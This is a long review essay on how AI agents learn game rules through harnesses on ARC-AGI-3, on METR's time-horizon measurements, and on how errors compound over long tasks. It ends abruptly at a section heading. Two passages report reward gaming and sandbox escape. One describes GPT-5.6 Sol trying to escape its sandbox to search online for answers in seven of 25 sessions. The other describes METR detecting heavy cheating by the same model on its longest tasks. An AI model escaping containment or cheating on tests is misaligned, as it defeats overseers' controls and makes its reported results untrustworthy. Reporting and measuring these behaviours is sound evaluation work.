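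The researchers turned on two settings that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. Compaction summarises old material when space runs out, whereas the standard harness deletes it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to reinterpret the game at each move.

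With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% across the same settings, which suggests that longer reasoning helped mainly by reconstructing information the harness had discarded. The standard run also cost less at maximum effort, about $26,000 compared with about $48,000 at medium effort, because the model finished games in fewer moves.

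### Writing the rules as a program

Other harnesses go beyond memory. Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, makes the model work like a physicist:

1. The model decides which cells form objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that computes how an action changes them.
3. It runs the program on the moves made so far and corrects it wherever the prediction differs from what happened.
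4. It looks for a winning sequence of actions inside the program, carries it out in the game, and revises the program or the plan if something unexpected happens.

The program in step 2 is Nau's γ, except that the model has worked it out from observation. Searching it for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal is planning by the strictest definition. The world model is in a file that anyone can inspect, which avoids much of the argument over what happens inside the network.

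A program can match every past move and still be wrong. In Locksmith, a program might contain the incorrect rule that every unusual tile changes the key's shape. It would match every move on the first level but fail when a tile changed the key's colour.

Schema reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. The public games are also the easier ones. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the same 25 games show how much a harness can change results.

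| Harness | What it gives the model | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize standard | Brief notes and recent moves | 13.3% |
| OpenAI | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Jeremy Berman | A computer and a log of the game | 73.7% |
| NVIDIA | A simulator, memory and a prediction with each batch of moves | 85.1% |
| Schema | The four steps above | 95.35% |
| Sergey Rodionov | Files, Python and programs that check the model's simulator | About 99% |

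NVIDIA's figure is in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), and Berman's is in 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026). The runs used different reasoning effort levels and move limits, so small differences in the table mean little.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested which parts of such a harness matter by comparing four versions of an agent, all of which could use files and Python. The first only had to describe the game's rules in words. The second also had to maintain them as a working program, the third had to simplify that program from time to time, and the fourth also had to make it reproduce every recorded observation exactly.

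With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a better model or more reasoning effort often raised the score more than a change of version did. The fourth version always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. GPT-5.5 scored higher with a description in words than when it had to write a program, at both levels of reasoning effort that Rodionov tried. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the first version finished every level and took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Sol was released after the public games, so it may have seen material about them in training, and Rodionov draws no conclusion about private games.

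Berman's experiment suggests why the strongest models need less help. He gave Claude Opus 5 a computer without internet access, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far. Nothing in the prompt told it to build a simulator. Opus 5 still wrote 269 programs, including code to read the grid in all 25 games, a search function in 23 and a complete playable simulation in nine. It scored 96.2% at a total cost of $540. The article sets this beside the model's official 30.2%, but that score comes from the harder private games, so the computer does not account for the whole difference. (GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same set-up, tried to get out of its sandbox and look for answers online in seven of 25 sessions. Opus 5 never did.)

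### Removing a handicap or supplying the skill

Constantin (2026) makes the sceptical case in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The ARC Prize Foundation had itself argued against custom harnesses when it launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In tests for *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0% either way. Someone who designs a harness around certain games can build part of the solution into it, in which case the score partly measures the designer's intelligence.

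According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet later said that official scores may use general settings available to any customer, provided the foundation reports the settings and their cost, but not harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

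For GPT-6 Astra, the adapter looks much more like the removal of a handicap, since a fair test of whether a person can learn a game would not erase their memory after each move. The adapter contains nothing about the games and preserves only the model's own work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings, on easier games, so the settings cannot be the main source of a score of 99.9%.

However, the standard harness does measure how well a model copes when it can keep only the notes it chooses. This is useful because an agent needs the same skill when its context fills up many times in a long job. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on this measure by 11 percentage points.

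Schema differs because its designers supplied a method as well as a memory. Models of early 2026 probably owed part of their ability to that method. Opus 5 later chose much the same method without any prompting, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on private games using its own rules and shorthand. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would become part of the models, as chain-of-thought prompting did, and this seems to have happened within months.

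The remaining failures may have little to do with planning. Models receive the grid as text, so they first have to recognise shapes in long rows of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper on the offline competition, argues that this step affects scores more than planning does. *ARC-AGI-3* argues the opposite, because Opus 4.6 could play some games almost perfectly from the same text once it had the right strategy. Both could be true, since the offline systems use smaller models and perception varies between models.

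The games are also more orderly than most workplaces. ARC Prize points out that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that each game has a fixed goal the player can reach. An agent in a company may press the same button twice and get different results because a colleague changed something in between. Its experiments can also do damage, whereas in most of these games it can undo a move or restart the level. Although GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people, the run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 a game.

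### Whether anything learned lasts

Working out a game counts as learning, since experience in the early levels changes how the agent plays the later ones. But none of this learning carried over from one of the 25 games to the next. The model's weights did not change during these runs, Berman's set-up threw away each game's programs before the next began, and Rodionov's agents kept no files or memories between games.

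An agent can store what it learns in its context, in files outside the model, or in its weights. The context is the easiest place, but compaction shortens it and can lose details. A summary might record that the tile changes the key but leave out that three visits bring back the original shape. Files avoid this because the agent can keep everything and look up only what it needs. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the foundation's 2026 prize for the best paper with a method that lets the model use code to search a complete record of what it saw and did. The makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, cite research in which a searchable log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness at similar scores. Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts, which remain available when the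 context window fills up.

Files could also carry lessons from one task to another. *Continual Harness* (Karten) describes an agent that stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt as it plays, without resets. The agent started the video games Pokémon Red and Emerald with no earlier memory or hand-made tools and reached early to middle milestones. All of its improvement was in the harness, so the same model without the harness's files would have none of it.

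ARC-AGI-3 is poorly suited to measuring this kind of progress, because its designers rejected games that were too alike. They counted two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. Lessons about one game's rules should therefore help little with the next, though general tools might help more. Opus 5 wrote grid-reading code 25 times, and a library kept between games could have saved some of that work.

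A system can change its weights during a test through test-time training, making a few training updates on the examples in a new puzzle before answering it. For a while this was the leading method on the foundation's earlier puzzles, and it reached 53.5% on the first ARC test in 2024. A model with 4 billion weights won the 2025 contest on the second test with 24%, and it cost $0.20 per task according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Such systems usually discard the updates after each puzzle, so changes to the weights don't necessarily last longer than written notes.

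Experience permanently changes a model's weights mainly through later training. Frieder's system records every token its agents produce, along with the probability the model gave it, so that the runs can be used later for reinforcement learning. After six hours of play, one of the entries switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning, but that training had finished before the test began, and no weights were trained on the test games. Similarly, Cursor's use of its users' data improves the next version of the model rather than the agent doing the work.

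For a task that takes hours, notes seem to be enough for an agent to learn its environment. The rules of a small game fit on a page, and the best agents find them, write them down and use them. An agent that worked with the same clients for a year would accumulate thousands of notes, some out of date, and would have to work out which were relevant before reading them. A person in that job would also gain judgement that is hard to write down. The 2026 results show that agents can learn a new environment without changing their weights, but only if the environment is small enough to describe in a few files.

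## How long a task agents can complete

It is hard to tell how big a job an agent could take on from its scores on block puzzles and video games. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

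### Timing people, then agents

The method is set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, add some details from their re-analysis of the data:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. The version from January 2026 has 228 of them.
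2. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, usually about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in 2 hours and 8 hours, that is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours. For 29% of the tasks METR has no valid timing and uses an expert's value instead.
3. An agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people.
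4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it passes through 80%.

The curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. α is higher for more able agents, and β measures how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. At the 50% horizon h the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂ h = α/β and the formula becomes

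p = 1 / (1 + exp(β log₂(t/h)))

GPT-5, a model from August 2025, makes a convenient historical example. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that quotes METR's results. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so

β = ln 4 / log₂(137/25) = 1.386 / 2.454 = 0.565

For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes and log₂(480/137) is 1.81, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(0.565 × 1.81)), or about 26%. The same curve gives 94% for a five-minute task, 66% for a one-hour task and 9% for a 40-hour task. Extending the curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

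The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could work on them at the same time. The 88 hours that OpenAI's agents spent on Navier–Stokes are not a time horizon, because they count the agents' time rather than a person's.

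A model can succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From two seconds to a working week

On November 20, 2026, METR published a new version of its time horizon chart. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and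 colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work that could speed up AI research.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
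| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About a working week |

The GPT-2 figure comes from a news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The two Claude figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR has changed its tasks and software over time, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, after m months it is

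h = h₀ × 2^(m/d)

The time horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 137 minutes for GPT-5, which is 12 doublings in about six and a half years. That is one doubling every six and a half months, close to the figure that Kwa and colleagues estimated from 12 models. They had already found that growth between 2023 and 2025 was about 20% faster than over the whole period. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold.

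Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found an acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It points out that AI companies have deliberately worked on both fields, where answers are easy to check, so progress may have sped up less elsewhere.

### Too few long tasks

In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had enlarged its task set in January, but only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The longest took about 30 hours. When an agent solves nearly all the shorter tasks, these few determine where its success rate crosses 50%.

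These estimates can be very imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

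By June, METR had evaluated Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged the model to be roughly in line with the trend, based partly on extra evidence from Anthropic.

### Cheating on the longest tasks

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a different problem. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. Cheating here means raising the score by exploiting flaws in the test or using methods that the task rules out. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

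| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. It is about nine times the length of the longest task, so it depends on extrapolating the curve far beyond anything the agent attempted. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

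None of the three rules shows how long a task the model could complete without cheating. Counting a cheated 20-hour task as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task properly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement, and notes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The first rule still seems right for somebody deciding whether to give the model a job, because a result obtained by cheating is of little use to them.

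METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, partly because of other test scores from OpenAI and partly because of the long-term trend. This was a reasonable way to interpret an unclear measurement, but because METR used the trend to judge both Sol and Mythos 5, the two models add little independent support to it.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

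A horizon is only as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in those times. METR's averages leave out people who failed. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours, and a third gives up after 12. METR would record 4 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times, although the typical person probably needs longer. Allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

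The logarithm explains why. If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and

log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h

An error that changes every measurement by the same factor moves the whole line on METR's logarithmic chart up or down but keeps its slope. An error changes the slope only if it affects long tasks more than short ones, or new models more than old ones. ErnestScribbler describes one such error that the public data cannot rule out. If METR timed stronger people on its harder tasks, the times it recorded for those tasks were too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

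Other errors would make the growth look too fast. A critic of the chart, replying to readers at Transformer, argues that AI companies are aggressively training their models for benchmarks like this one, which would raise the scores of recent models most. METR's use of new tasks only partly guards against this. When METR re-estimated 14 models on its enlarged task set in January 2026, the results generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a study of the same data, notes that 155 tasks appear in both sets, so the second estimate is not an independent replication of the first.

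The shape of the curve is another assumption. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and calls the logistic curve a convenient form that isn't based on a theory of problem-solving. A curve in which success decays exponentially with the time a task takes humans ranked the models in much the same order, but the two curves can predict very different success rates far from the 50% point. For GPT-5, the logistic curve gives a 26% chance of finishing an eight-hour task, while an exponential curve with the same 50% horizon would give 9%.

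The 80% horizon depends especially heavily on the curve. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that its 80% figures are not fully independent estimates, because one curve with two parameters has to fit both short and long tasks. If an agent improves only on very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% point can move to a shorter length even though the agent hasn't become worse at any task. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

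Nguyen and Fithian made the most thorough check of the curve's shape. They used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and replaced log₂ t in METR's formula with a flexible function:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI model. METR's version assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that this is roughly true for most task lengths but not between 2 and 30 minutes, where f is nearly flat. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is barely harder for a model than one that takes 5 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

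To test whether the flexible curve was better, they divided the tasks into families of related ones, fitted the curve on some families and predicted the results on the others. The flexible curve did better than METR's on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. The two curves are almost the same for the strongest models. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies within the flat stretch, so a small change in the model's ability could have changed that horizon a lot.

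Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show how ability has grown more accurately than it shows the equivalent time in minutes or hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, which comes from the data and is not built into the statistical model.

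Horizons on well-specified software tasks have grown exponentially since 2019, and since 2025 they have doubled about every four months. This trend has held up better than the exact hours. An estimate that a particular model can do 40-hour tasks could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and possibly by much more. It is also unclear how long the growth will last. METR's early data fitted an exponential much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but Moss later found that four reasonable statistical models fitted the enlarged data about equally well while giving very different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks longer than 30 hours may not follow the same pattern as shorter ones.

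### Forecasts against the record

Recent forecasts that simply extended the trend have mostly been too low. In January 2026, when the record was about 5 hours, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance each to less than about 15 hours and more than about 40. The long-run trend alone would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week means 40 hours, it is at the upper edge of her range, although METR measured it with a different set of tasks.

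Forecasts of a sharper acceleration did worse in 2025. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours. The *AI 2027* scenario had a faster-than-exponential curve that reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. A commenter on tdo's post considered GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against that scenario.

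That scenario's creators have since become more confident again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that in 2027 a company will prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Their main reason is a separate METR estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI. Doubling times for software tasks are poor evidence for this forecast, because research also involves deciding what is worth doing.

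The news summary that gives GPT-2's horizon also reports a forecast, based on the trend, that AI models would handle month-long tasks sometime between 2027 and 2031. A month of full-time work is about four 40-hour weeks, which is two doublings from GPT-6 Astra's reported level. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, agents would reach that length by about the middle of 2027, near the early end of the forecast range. METR would need reliable month-long tasks to confirm that they had.

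### Clean tasks and judgement

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and do not require knowledge of a particular company. METR times people who are new to the task, so it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An engineer who has worked on a program for years might need only half an hour to fix a fault that takes a newcomer two hours, so the agents' horizons would be shorter if METR timed experienced employees instead. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

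Outside software, the time a task takes a person may not be a good guide to how hard it is for an agent. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with very different horizons. The critic at Transformer replies that many of those comparisons use guessed human times and have the same problems of realism, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Nguyen and Fithian cite two cases in which human time predicted AI success poorly: METR's tests of video understanding and a study by Mertens and colleagues of a wide range of paid work. If longer tasks are not reliably harder for an agent, a time horizon is little help to an employer deciding which tasks to give it.

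Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes the trend by comparing it with figures from inside AI companies. He estimates that extending METR's chart using a broader index of AI capabilities gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work and 177 times Google's, so those estimates are about 12 and 9 minutes. He also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extended trend between June and October.

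Naam's ratios exaggerate how far METR's measurements were wrong. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from another index, and an 80% horizon is the less reliable of METR's two figures. When he compares the same models instead of the latest frontier, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Even those gaps are too large for the shape of a curve to explain. OpenAI reported in November that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. The slower growth is the more serious part of Naam's argument because it suggests that the trend, and not just the hours, may depend on clean tasks, though four months is a short period to judge by.

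METR has begun to test work that can't be checked quickly. By September 2026, its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 included a restricted version of a public competition in training a small language model, where the agent has a number to improve, and a set of conceptual arguments with quality ratings, where it must recognise a good argument. In the November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new tests for AI models, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

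One would expect this pattern from models trained on rewards that a program can check. Mythos 5 had shown a similar weakness in June. On an open-ended research task, METR found that it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. A model can score better on the competition without having better judgement. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

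Judgement has improved too, though it is hard to say how fast. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. These ratings have no natural unit like hours, and each one takes an expert's time. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

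## Whether small errors add up over long tasks

A week's work for a person consists of thousands of small steps, and an agent can get any of them wrong. In March 2023, at a debate at New York University, LeCun showed a slide arguing that this dooms language models on long answers. Suppose each token has the same probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the model never finds its way back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

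P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. In a thread that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun adds that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. A solution, he thinks, would need models that do not generate text one token after another.

The formula works just as well for the steps of a task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around to find H, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s if it gets each step right with probability p:

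H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Sinha and colleagues find reason for hope in the same arithmetic. Once accuracy per step is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a score on single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long. The length of tasks that models finish can therefore keep growing exponentially while scores on short questions level off.

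### Independent errors and errors that nobody repairs

LeCun's slide states one of its formula's assumptions with the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Long tasks succeed more often than the formula predicts when errors cluster. Suppose half of an agent's runs contain no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate at each step. The average rate is still 1%, but 57% of runs get through 100 steps without an error, compared with 37% if every run had the average rate. Errors can also cluster at particular points. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small share of "key tokens" accounts for most of the risk of error, and that their number grows more slowly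 than the length of the text. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% error rate and the rest are almost never wrong, the answer is correct about 82% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

The assumption that nobody repairs an error matters more for agents. In the login repair, the agent's first edit broke another test, and the agent then undid the edit. Such repairs lower the rate of lasting errors, as a human reviewer's checks do. If the agent fixes a share r of its errors before they do harm, the rate falls from e to e × (1 − r). Fixing 90% of errors this way lowers a 1% error rate to 0.1% and raises the 50% length from 69 steps to 693. A good checker can therefore help as much as cutting the model's own error rate tenfold. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but says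 the formula wrongly describes a system that has a checker and can recover from its errors.

### A half-life for agents

LeCun's formula counts steps, which are hard to define in a real task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. If h is its 50% time horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

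p = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The proposal also explains why METR found that 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same pace, since halving the failure rate doubles both. Ord took the rough fit with METR's data as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were poor at recovering after a subtask failed.

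GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes shows where this differs from METR's logistic curve. The table also includes a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is Ord's original formula, and with k below 1 the failure rate falls over time. The table uses k = 0.6, which is typical for agents but was not fitted to GPT-5.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Chance of finishing an eight-hour task |
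|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 2 minutes | 44 minutes | 9% |
| METR's logistic curve | 29 seconds | 25 minutes | 26% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 7 seconds | 21 minutes | 23% |

If METR's curve is right, the constant rate overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. *tdko's Shortform* quotes a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. That range contains all three values, so the 80% horizon alone cannot show whether the constant rate or the curve is right.

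In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. Ord was convinced by a reanalysis of METR's data in which every model had a k below 1, meaning that the risk of failure at each moment falls as a task goes on. The value for people was about 0.37, so people with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord also warned that the data are insufficient to tell which curve is right at 99% success, the level that much useful work requires.

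The failure rate can appear to fall in this way even if agents do not become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. The 50% horizon for the whole set is then about 2.4 hours. At eight hours the agent still finishes 25% of tasks, whereas a single half-life of 2.4 hours would give 10%. Nearly all of its successes at that length are on the easier tasks, which makes the failure rate seem to fall.

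Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that a mix of constant failure rates can produce any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's published horizons meet this condition, but the steeper curve that the study fitted to METR's earlier data for GPT-5 does not meet it. The study also used repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from changes during a task. It found no evidence that failure rates fall as agents work, and some evidence that they rise for the strongest models.

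That result holds only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. The study tested this with a chain of sums in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When the researchers gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short task.

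### Carrying out a plan that somebody else made

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes while carrying out the plan, so they designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "river" is 14 and "table" is −9, the total goes from 0 to 14 to 5.

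All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without a chain of thought, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall to 50%. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even when the researchers counted only whether the model had updated its previous total correctly.

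Either the longer context or the model's own mistakes in it could explain the fall. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy still dropped somewhat, though it barely fell for models with more than 200 billion weights. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning, and larger models were no more resistant to it. This makes sense for a network trained to continue text, because the most plausible continuation of a history full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

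Under LeCun's assumptions, self-conditioning would make no difference because the first error would ruin the answer. But it hurts an agent that could still recover, because its mistakes make it less accurate when it needs to repair them.

With their chain of thought switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many earlier answers in the history were wrong, even if all of them were. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. A simpler possible explanation is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers. Removing old turns also helped models without a chain of thought, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

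Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words. GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5 would be making about one error every 10,000 steps and Gemini about one every 540.

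Adding numbers is very different from ordinary office work, and a model can add a list in any order, so a single long turn is easier than a chain in which each step depends on the last. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could maintain a written counter where they had failed to maintain a running total, because the counter only rises by one. But inserting blocks of other text into the context damaged the counter far more than the model's handling of the current item.

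### A million moves without a mistake

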